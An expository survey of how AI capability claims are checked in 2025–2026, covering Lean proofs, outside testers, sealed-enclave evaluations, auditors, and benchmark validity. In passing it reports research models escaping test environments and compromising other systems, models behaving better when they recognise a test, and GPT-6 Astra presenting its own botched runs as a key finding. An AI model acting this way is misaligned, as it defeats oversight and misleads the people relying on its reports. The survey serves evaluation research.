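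The Lean proof is enough evidence of capability despite the mismatch. But the mismatch matters to mathematicians who want to use the methods. A student who learns a technique from the paper can't rely on the Lean proof to confirm the lemma that introduces it.

### Checked and digested proofs

On the day of the Riemann announcement, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed three new results in order of how "digested" they were. All three came with Lean proofs, and Alpöge had worked on all of them with AI.

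The most digested proof showed that a smooth flow without friction can break down in finite time, even without an outside force. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written it up for other mathematicians to read. A similar proof for fluids with friction came next. Tao called its paper "technically human-readable". Its overall strategy was clear because it followed one of the routes that experts had expected to work, but the proof still needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof was the least digested because it existed only in Lean.

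A checked proof establishes that a theorem is true, and a digested one also lets people understand why. Lean can accept a correct proof that nobody has read, and mathematicians who understand a proof's strategy well may still overlook a mistake in it.

*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) explains why this matters to mathematicians. Their aim is understanding, Cohn writes, and answers are useful but secondary. People who lack that understanding often don't know which question to ask. Tao (2026) made a related point on Mastodon in September, before the fluid problems were solved. He wrote that the Navier-Stokes question had little direct practical importance, because engineers already simulate fluids well. Much of its value lay in the ideas people would develop while solving it, he argued, and a solution generated mainly by AI could spoil the problem as a source of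 further advances.

Lean may also encourage researchers to announce results before they can explain them. A September post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes Lean's use in the Navier-Stokes papers as a time-stamp, used to claim a theorem first and write it up later. Buckmaster had held back one result until Lean verified it.

Digestion gives someone judging an AI system a different kind of evidence. Experts who understand a proof can say whether its main idea is new or adapts a known method, as the First Proof referees did with the problem about Möbius bands. Experts could not yet make that judgement in detail about the Riemann proof.

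### Hundreds of results at once

OpenAI had released AI-generated mathematics on a much larger scale on October 6. Buzzard counted 722 papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. In *This is normal bad work*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Huiberts (2026) counted 719 documents and said they contained 372 results.

Among 290 theorems with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 for which the code did not state the main theorem, let alone prove it. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper, which is impressive in itself but narrower than the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved every main theorem, only that it accompanied the papers. For many of the other theorems, nobody had yet worked through all four of Buzzard's questions, although he had no reason to expect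 failures.

By mid-November, OpenAI had retracted three of the papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formal checking prevents such mistakes, because the same error affected all three and more than half of all the papers had no Lean code.

Huiberts objected to the release as a whole. She wrote that the papers were hard to follow, gave too little credit for earlier ideas and split the results into too many pieces. She saw the results as a by-product of OpenAI's internal testing and thought that an expert who had found any one of them would have had a duty to explain it properly. Tao later used similar language on a podcast. *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies "do some minimal cleanup" on the proofs.

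These complaints are about the papers' value to mathematics. As evidence of what the model can do, hundreds of results are stronger than one. A single solved problem might have been unusually easy, or suited to a technique the model could already use. That explanation becomes less likely as the solutions spread across more areas. But the number of papers exaggerates the number of separate achievements, and results that use the same idea should not each count as new evidence.

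As with the Erdős problems, a success rate can't be calculated from the number of solutions alone. A low rate would matter little to a company that can check the output automatically, but a great deal to a mathematician with one particular problem to solve.

Huiberts allowed that the model might have generated the texts "with the press of a button". If each proof really came from one prompt with no further help, the model would deserve credit for the main ideas, rather than a mathematician who guided it. Readers can't tell from a proof how many prompts came before it, so they would need the full records of the runs, including those that failed. The scale of the release is indirect evidence against close human guidance, which would have taken a great many experts for hundreds of problems.

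Huiberts also said that ChatGPT users had already found some of the same results and were writing them up when OpenAI published. As with the unit distance problem, those results are therefore stronger evidence of what products already on sale could do than of a jump in ability.

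## Outside testers, sealed questions and audits, 2025 to 2026

Anyone with enough computing power can recheck a Lean proof, whoever wrote it, but checking a benchmark score means running the test again, which outsiders often can't do with the leading models. In the Science article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz gives the example of disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but writes that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it.

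### What an outsider needs to repeat a test

To replicate a closed model's score, an outsider needs access to the right model, a full description of the test setup, enough money, and freedom to publish the result.

To test the right model, outsiders need a named version that the developer promises not to change. Outsiders whom HyperWrite let query Reflection 70B on a private server could not tell what was running there. Even an honest company may update a product between its own test and the outsider's, and a lower score is then weak evidence against the original claim.

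Outsiders have to be able to copy the test setup. Google (2026) described its tests of Gemini 3.5 Flash on several benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it ran its own models with the benchmark's default software and took competitors' results from the public leaderboard. Anyone with access to the model can repeat that. On SWE-bench Pro, it averaged five runs and followed the official method, but used an internal version of its Antigravity software. Outsiders can't copy that software, and a change of setup can move a score by tens of points, as ARC-AGI-3 showed.

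The cost of testing matters because a single run is a weak check. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, its score typically varies by about five points between runs, so an outsider who measures 46% has not contradicted a developer who reported 52%. Averaging 25 runs would cut the variation to about one point, at 25 times the cost. At the prices in First Proof's October round, 25 runs on its ten problems would cost $900 for GPT-6 Astra and about $47,000 for ProofCouncil.

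A tester who needs the developer's permission to publish may end up releasing only the good results. Epoch AI's contract for FrontierMath let it publish scores, but Epoch could not name OpenAI as the sponsor until OpenAI agreed.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that auditors typically have the same access as any paying customer and rarely see training data, code or training records.

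Someone with only a customer's access can check whether a product reaches its advertised score, but cannot search the training data for leaked questions or test a model that is not on sale.

### ARC Prize, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis

Three organisations do much of the regular retesting, and they work differently.

ARC Prize runs only its own benchmarks. Developers can practise on the public games and report their own scores, but for an official score ARC Prize runs the model itself on games it has not published. It uses both of the setups that gave GPT-6.2 Astra its two different scores. Testing a closed model means sending the hidden games to the developer's servers, so ARC Prize calls this set "semi-private". It keeps a fully private set for contests in which entrants submit their programs to be run without an internet connection.

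Epoch AI runs private benchmarks such as FrontierMath and reruns other people's benchmarks in its own setup. The released version of o3 scored 10% in Epoch's test, while readers remembered a score of 25%. Artificial Analysis covers more models than Epoch. It runs the same tests on each one and combines the results into an index, which makes models easy to compare but doesn't show how each did on any one task.

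| Tester | Where its money comes from | What it keeps private |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Donations to a nonprofit foundation | The games used for official scores |
| Epoch AI | Grants to a nonprofit, commissioned benchmarks, fees for its verifiers | Most FrontierMath problems, and its failed attempts at open problems |
| Artificial Analysis | Subscriptions and private testing, with AI companies among its customers | Some of its own questions, and its work for clients |

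All three testers have some conflict of interest. Artificial Analysis sells services to companies that it ranks, and OpenAI paid for Epoch's best-known benchmark. ARC Prize does less commercial work, but it promotes the importance of the test it uses to judge models. Their income comes from different sources, though, so a result that two of them find separately is more convincing than one reported by a single tester. When they disagree, the most likely cause is a difference in test setup.

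None of the three can see the runs that a developer makes in private.

### Public questions or private ones

If the makers of a benchmark publish its questions, developers can train on them, but if they keep the questions hidden, readers can't judge their quality. Leaked questions are a common problem. In 2023 the researcher Horace He gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones.

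Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a benchmark can be partly public and partly private. They divide it into *content* and *design*. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for marking answers, and the formula that turns the marks into a score. The design is the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They plot five tests on a map with one axis for content and one for design.

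| Test | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
| HELM, Stanford University's collection of language model tests | Public | Public, with detailed documentation |
| SEAL, Scale AI's leaderboards | Private | Only broad categories are public |
| NIST's face recognition test | Mostly private | Partly public, with published procedures |
| Chatbot Arena | Mostly private, because users keep writing new questions | Partly public |
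| SAT, the American college entrance exam | Private | Public, with published studies of what it predicts |

Truong and colleagues recommend the SAT's combination of private content and public design. The College Board, which runs the exam, keeps its current questions secret but publishes what they are meant to test and how well scores predict university grades. A critic who hasn't seen the current questions can therefore still dispute whether the SAT measures readiness for university.

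The case for hiding test content comes partly from economics. Ederer, Holden and Meyer studied an employer who rewards a worker for two kinds of task and says only that one of two weightings will apply. A worker who knew the weighting would put all their effort into whichever task paid better, while a risk-averse worker who didn't know it would divide their effort between the two. Similarly, a developer who can't tell whether a test will give more weight to programming or law has a reason to improve its model at both. This reasoning rests on mathematical models rather than studies of AI companies. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that, in some of these models, openness works better when the people being tested respond by improving instead of gaming the test.

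Scale AI uses unpublished questions for its leaderboards and excludes models that may already have seen them, but this secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating its tests or looking at individual mistakes. Scale also sells training data to AI developers. If the people who write its tests and the people who write its training data work on similar tasks, its customers' models may score higher than their competitors' even if no one leaks a question.

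The map's division into content and design is unclear about scoring. Truong and colleagues count the marking rule and the scoring formula as content, which they would hide, but elsewhere they list scoring methods among the things a benchmark should publish. They criticise the Arena for using a known, fixed formula that developers can aim at, but outsiders can recalculate the Arena's ratings from its votes only because that formula is public. Hiding the scoring formula does more damage to outside checks than hiding the questions.

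Testing a closed AI model on private questions sends their full text to the developer's servers, which can store it, whereas a person who sits the SAT remembers few of the questions. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend replacing questions regularly and limiting how often each one is used.

NIST avoids the problem in its face recognition test by having vendors hand over their software and running it on images the vendors never see. The leading AI companies will not hand over their models. A model's *weights*, the billions of numbers it learns in training, are the companies' most valuable property, and anyone with a copy could run the model.

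### The sealed evaluation of August 2026

If a developer won't share its model's weights and a tester won't share its questions, each could send its material to a computer that neither can look into. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argued for protecting both sides in this way in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. On August 27, 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google had used this method to evaluate one of its own models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

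Two organisations tested the model separately. AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, used questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions. Both organisations tried to get the model to produce harmful material. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, supplied PySyft, the program that coordinated the tests. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's responses.

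The computer was a *secure enclave*, a machine that hides its work even from its owner. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it provides two guarantees.

The enclave keeps data private by encrypting its memory. The chip creates a new key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, and no software can read the key. A technician at the data centre who removed the memory would find only encrypted data.

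The enclave also lets outsiders check which software it is running. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages with a signature nobody else can forge. As the enclave starts up, it calculates a *hash* of each layer of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The chip then signs the list of hashes to produce an *attestation*. Each party adds a random number to its request, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.

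A hash is useful only if people know which program it identifies. Anyone with the published source code can build the program, calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the attestation. This works only if the code always builds into exactly the same file, in which case one honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substituted program.

Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes everything. Once each has used the attestation to check that the enclave is running that program, both can safely enter their balances.

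A sealed test of an AI model follows the same idea:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The tester prepares the questions and the code that asks them.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
3. Both parties request an attestation and check it.
4. If necessary, each party uploads a fake version of its model or questions, so that the other can write code that will work with the real one.
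5. Both upload their real material and code through encrypted connections.
6. Each party reads the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the parties agreed should have it, and shuts down.

The code may also contain trade secrets, so reading it can be a problem. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list. The list might allow code to add and multiply tables of numbers but not to open a network connection. The tester then can't see how the model works, but knows that the hidden code can't send the questions out.

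### What the pilot established

The pilot showed that two organisations could use this procedure with material they wanted to protect. MLCommons supplied questions from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them.

Trask and colleagues report no scores, so their paper is evidence about the method and not about the model's safety. They also give no price. They say an enclave slows computing by less than 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia, which makes the chips, and not from the pilot.

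According to the paper, the pilot fell short of its design. Google could not rebuild its software from publicly inspectable parts without a large engineering effort, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confine the rest to an agreed list, a limitation it knowingly accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same file, because the process uses Google's private signing keys. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

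Because of each of these gaps, AVERI had to trust Google. An enclave usually protects a customer's data from the cloud provider, which could read it only by conspiring with the chip manufacturer. In this pilot, AVERI was hiding its questions from Google, the model's owner, but Google was also the cloud provider that owned the machine and vouched for the software on it. The encryption still made the questions much harder for Google to read, even by accident, than if AVERI had sent them to an ordinary Gemini server. Running the enclave on another company's cloud would have been a stronger test.

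The test was also limited in size. Flash-Lite was small enough for the whole test to run on a single Nvidia H100 chip, but the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step. OpenMined and its partners had warned in an earlier paper that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could reveal secrets about a model.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The pilot was meant to show how two organisations would agree on a test. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked anything valuable. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Computing took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that,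 and people spent the other 96% proposing, reading and approving the test.

The 2026 paper likewise concludes that negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code had replaced computing speed as the main obstacle. A larger enclave would not reduce that work. The paper expresses the hope that checking an attestation will one day be as simple as looking for the padlock symbol in a web browser. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, is also interested in the method. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a joint research agreement in March.

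The participants wrote the published account themselves. Half of the 30 people who signed the technical paper work for Google, including Andrew Trask, who is also at OpenMined. OpenMined's largest acknowledged support for this work is a multi-year commitment from Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder, but it also lists Google, Microsoft and Meta among its early backers. The paper's openness about its weaknesses counts in its favour, but a failed attempt by an outside security team to break the seal would be better evidence that it holds.

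### What a seal cannot prevent

Google and its partners called the test double-blind, but it was not double-blind in the scientific sense, because the pilot included only one model and AVERI's graders knew whose answers they were reading. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, so the doctors' hopes can't influence their judgement. In Google's pilot, a grader who expected Gemini to be safe, or unsafe, could have judged a borderline answer accordingly.

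The pilot therefore provided secrecy in both directions, which a drug trial doesn't need, but not the protection that its name implies. An enclave could provide both by running several companies' models and labeling their answers A, B and C, so that graders wouldn't know which model wrote which answer. First Proof blinded its graders without any special hardware, by removing the systems' names from the solutions that its referees read in October.

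Keeping the questions secret also does not improve them. If a set of prompts about cyberattacks is too easy to refuse, every model will look safe, and outside experts cannot point out the flaw because they cannot see the prompts. Truong and colleagues' advice to publish the design applies fully here.

Selective publication is also still possible, because the parties decide beforehand who receives the result. A developer could take sealed tests from five organisations under contracts that let it veto publication, then announce only the best of five genuine scores.

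The attestation also doesn't prove that the developer uploaded the model it sells. It identifies the software in the enclave, but the weights are private and the tester can't examine them. Meta could have submitted its experimental version of Llama 4 to a sealed test without anyone noticing that it was not the version people could download. A tester could look for such a switch by sending a few hundred harmless questions to both the sealed model and the public product and comparing the answers.

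Developers can also still train on material that resembles the hidden questions. The public may want this for a safety test, since a model that has practised refusing requests for weapons advice is probably safer. But when the test measures reasoning or programming, such practice produces the same narrow gains as other training towards a benchmark.

Another difficulty is what Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests models for deception, calls *evaluation awareness*, in which a model can tell a test from ordinary use and behaves better during the test. Hiding the questions from the company does not prevent this, because the model still sees them and may recognise a long series of requests for bomb recipes as a test. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including a view of the model's internal workings. An enclave could provide this access without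 releasing the weights, because the tester's code runs beside the model and could measure its internal activity. The developer would first have to approve that code.

The seal lets testers reuse good questions. Once a tester has sent its questions to a company's ordinary servers, it can no longer be sure that the company's next model hasn't trained on them. If the seal holds, the tester can use the same questions on this year's model and next year's, and a rise in the score is much less likely to come from a leak.

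### Better records of each test

Other proposals would change what testers and developers publish. An *Evaluation Card* is a standard summary that accompanies a score and states how the test was run. A useful card would name the exact model version, the software around it, the number of attempts, the spending limit, the scorer and who paid for the test. Google's notes on Gemini 3.5 Flash contain several of these facts, but in Google's own format. For competitors' models, Google generally used results at the highest reasoning settings, or the best it could find where those were missing. A standard card would let readers see immediately which companies' results came from matching conditions.

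Governments have begun to issue similar advice. A guide from NAAIMES (2026), a network of countries including Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, takes outside evaluators through a test step by step, including how to draw out a model's full ability. AISI recommends that evaluators test models with the kind of software real users would have, give uncertainty estimates in their reports, and state the main findings in language policymakers can follow.

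A card is still only the tester's description. An *audit trail* is the underlying record of every question, answer, score and software version, and the time of each run. In their leaderboard audit, Yang and colleagues could not rule out leaks, partly because developers and organisers had not kept such records. An audit trail also lets outsiders find problems that a score does not show, such as the looked-up answers that Cursor found.

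For its October round, First Proof published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the source code, the referees' reports, the costs and the system logs. This record includes information that a mathematician deciding whether to use a system would want, beyond the number of problems it solved. For example, the referees judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, against seven of ProofCouncil's, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average marks for how they were written.

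First Proof can publish everything because it writes new problems for each round. A benchmark that reuses hidden questions would become unusable if it did the same. It could instead publish the scores and costs of every run, and show the full logs to an outside reviewer who agreed to keep them secret.

The most demanding proposal is to publish all runs, including the failures. This addresses selective reporting, but it only works if someone can confirm that the list is complete. Medical researchers have partly solved this problem by registering trials in advance, which makes missing results easy to notice. An AI tester could similarly announce that it will run a named model three times in a stated setup, then report all three scores. Advance registration is harder for a developer, which may run a benchmark hundreds of times while building a model. Only someone with access to the developer's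 computing records could confirm that it had reported every run.

### Auditors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, several AI companies promised to let in independent evaluators. Anthropic pledged to host them with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on September 12. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on November 16, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz considered the organisations credible choices and was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but he thought the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge because they did not give evaluators the same access as employees.

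OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises that AI companies signed in September. On December 3, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to form internal safety teams. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Because the commitment is about safety, an auditor hired under it might never examine the benchmark scores in a product announcement.

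Giving an auditor access doesn't guarantee that it will learn anything. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the promised access produces useful results. An auditor may spend a month in a company's offices, attend meetings and read summaries prepared by staff, and still not know whether a particular score is right. Its report becomes evidence when it states a specific claim, how the auditor tested it, and the result.

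Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they evaluate. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published six days after Altman's pledge. The signatories ask that AI companies not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that evaluators accept no payment that depends on what they find. They also ask that evaluators have full control over what they write and disclose how much access they had. They want each company to host several organisations and to let them say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.

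These conditions allow a company to pay its evaluator, and even an evaluator with a fixed fee can still worry about whether the company will invite it back. Government funding, or a levy that all the companies pay into a common fund, would weaken that pressure.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put a great deal of money into AI safety. An evaluator with such ties might be too ready to find danger, and one that depends on a company's fees might overlook it. Hosting several evaluators with different backers, as the letter proposes, is a reasonable answer to both suspicions. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, notes that people question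 the state of the science as well as the field's independence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A company would benefit from advertising a clean audit even if the auditor had checked very little.

AVERI's founder Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, wants audits that don't rely only on what AI companies say about themselves. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes the institute as a think tank that tries to make such audits possible, rather than as an auditor. AVERI has proposed four levels of assurance, and readers of any audit would need to know which level it reached.

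To settle the doubts about benchmark scores, an auditor would have to do several things that no outsider can do now.

| What the auditor would need to do | What it could then establish |
|---|---|
| Read the computing records of every test run | Whether the company published only its best results |
| Search the training data for test questions and close copies | Whether the model had seen the test |
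| Compare the weights of the tested model with those of the product | Whether customers get the model that earned the score |
| Run fresh questions of its own choosing | Whether the score carries over to new tasks |
| Publish without the company's approval | Whether the audit itself is a selective account |

The auditor could test a company's claim to have published a complete list of its test runs without inspecting every run. It could pick 60 runs at random from the computing records and look for each one in the list. If more than 5% of the runs were missing from the list, the chance of finding all 60 would be less than 5%. This works only if the auditor draws the sample itself, from records that the company has not edited.

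Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some findings, such as instructions for making a weapon or an unfixed software flaw. An auditor can agree to leave those out, but it should still be free to report that it asked for something and did not get it. If a company refused to let the auditor see its training data and the audit didn't mention the refusal, readers would assume that the auditor had checked the data and found nothing wrong.

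## What scores still predict about real work, 2025 to 2026

An auditor with full access could confirm that a score was genuine and still not know how useful the model would be at work. Benchmarks do tell us something about usefulness, since even a badly contaminated test will usually separate a very weak model from a very strong one. It is less clear how small the gap between two scores can be before it stops predicting which model will be more useful.

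### Rankings and absolute scores

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the study that introduced the Ladder leaderboard, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine. He defends them by distinguishing scores from rankings. A score depends on which questions the makers happened to choose, how strict the scorer is, and how long researchers have been practising on the test. If these factors raise or lower every model's score by about the same amount, the same model still comes first. Researchers deciding which of two designs to develop further only need to know which one ranks higher.

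The rebuilt ImageNet test is good evidence for this view, because every model scored more than ten points lower on it and their ranking barely changed.

A hypothetical example shows when the argument works. Model A can solve 70% of fresh questions of a given kind, and model B can solve 64%.

| What happens on the benchmark | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inflation | 70% | 64% | A by 6 points |
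| Both gain 8 points | 78% | 72% | A by 6 points |
| Both memorise the same half of the questions | 85% | 82% | A by 3 points |
| A gains 2 points and B gains 10 | 72% | 74% | B by 2 points |

When memorisation inflates two models' scores equally, it leaves their order intact but makes that order less reliable. If both models have memorised half the answers, only the other half of the test can show which is better. On a test of 500 questions, B would come out ahead by luck about 2% of the time without memorisation and about 8% of the time with it.

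In the last row, B wrongly ranks above A because its score is inflated by eight points more than A's, and the true gap is only six. This happened on the GSM8K arithmetic test, where Math-Shepherd, a small model, beat Claude 3 Opus by 2.4 points on the old questions and lost to it by 7 points on the new ones. Close competitors are the most likely to change places, and customers most often need to compare close competitors.

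ImageNet researchers mostly trained their models on the same pictures, so no team had much of an advantage. Developers of language models choose their own training data and rarely describe it. In their 2025 paper *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Hardt and colleagues proposed giving every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it. A model whose developer had already trained it on similar questions then gains little, while the others catch up. They tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Rankings from different benchmarks often contradicted one another without this shared training, and agreed much better after it.

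This is a strong defence of benchmarks as a research tool. It helps customers less, because testers must be able to train the model, which is easiest when the developer has released the weights. The method also ranks models by what they could do after that training, while customers use the product as sold.

### Combining many benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, including tests in quite different subjects. Testers can therefore combine many results into one number, as Epoch AI does in its Capabilities Index. In the form that Epoch introduced in 2025, the index predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

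1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how steeply scores rise with capability. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a is 0.1. A model rated 150 should then score 50%, one rated 160 should score 73%, and one rated 170 should score 88%. Epoch's software adjusts all the values together until the predictions fit the known scores as closely as possible. Two models can have ratings on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests they did take.

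An index also reduces the damage from any single faulty benchmark. Suppose contamination and grading mistakes push each score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 6 points. If these errors are independent, the error in the average of 16 benchmarks has a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites the law of large numbers as a reason for hope. But the errors aren't independent if a developer trains towards all 16 benchmarks. If that adds 6 points to each score, the average will also be 6 points too high, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind won't help.

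A model's overall score also doesn't show which tasks it does best. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index. On Epoch's separate index for software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A company that used the general index to choose a programming assistant would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

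Small gaps on the index are also uncertain. Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version on November 4, 2026, partly to better estimate that uncertainty, according to its *Our latest work*.

It is also unclear what the shared part of the scores represents. If a school tests children aged five to fifteen in reading, arithmetic and running, those who do well on one test will tend to do well on the others, mainly because older children are better at all three. A statistician who extracted one common factor from the results and called it "talent" would mostly be measuring age. Kearns found the same problem with language models, where the common factor often stands in for model size, the number of adjustable values in the model.

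Kearns compared two methods. Psychologists' factor models assume that a few hidden abilities, plus some measurement error, produce the scores, but they ignore an AI model's size. Computer scientists' scaling models predict performance from size, but they ignore measurement error and so fit the quirks of particular benchmarks. Kearns joined the two in a model where size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores, along with measurement error. When fitted to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of tests, the combined model no longer produced the dominant factor that stood in for size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling model did.

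This is evidence that benchmark scores contain information about distinct abilities and that better statistics can recover some of it. But Kearns used the estimated abilities to predict another benchmark score, which does not show whether they also predict success at a job. The method is also hard to apply to leading commercial models because developers seldom disclose the models' size.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

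The statistical methods start from whatever tasks the benchmark makers chose. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined those choices for hundreds of benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for words such as "benchmark" and "language model", which narrowed them to 2,189. A small language model screened out the clearly unsuitable papers, leaving 522. Then 29 specialists read those and kept 445, recording what each paper's authors said they were measuring, which tasks they used, how they scored the answers and what they concluded.

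Almost every paper had a weakness somewhere. Apart from the vague definitions and missing arguments for validity mentioned earlier, the reviewers found several problems that affect how well a score predicts real work:

- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- In 12.3%, the makers took all their questions from whatever material was easy to obtain, and another 27.0% did this for part of the test.
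- Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- Only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

Building a test from convenient material can subtly distort what it measures. The AIME, the school mathematics competition that xAI used to promote Grok 3, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a good score on such problems would not predict how a model handles large, awkward numbers. A test can also measure more skills than its makers intend. A model may fail a GSM8K question because it misread the story, reasoned badly or made an arithmetic error, and its score does not show which.

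The review's percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The sample also excludes benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including some of the best known.

Few of the 445 papers could have shown that their scores predict performance at work, because few tested tasks close to real work. In October 2026, Epoch published verdicts on a much smaller set of benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge four.

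### Epoch's own jobs

In October 2026, Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks of the kind its own staff do, to compare scores directly with real work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and planning experiments. Each model received roughly what a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

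Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Graders scored each task against a list of requirements based on the standards Epoch applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

A score of 65% does not mean that using the model would cut working time by 65%. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it tested too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, so a reader who trusted the report would have been worse off than one who had no report.

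Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that again none of the six met the standard for employees, but the gap between the leaders had changed.

| Model | Rating on Epoch's index | Average on Epoch's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | About level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |
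| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 174 | 82% |

In October, models three points apart on the index performed equally well on Epoch's work tasks. The gap on the tasks was 17 points in November, although the models' index scores were nearly equal. OpenAI's new model scored higher on the index than its predecessor, but both averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, a comparison that holds only if the tasks and grading were the same in both rounds.

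The index was better at predicting larger differences. Mantell and Stewart write that in October, models with downloadable weights, which trailed on Epoch's benchmarks, struggled even with well-defined tasks that the leading models handled well.

Eleven tasks are a small sample. If the difference between two models typically varies by 25 points from task to task, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap is then probably real, but a five-point gap would be very weak evidence that one model is better.

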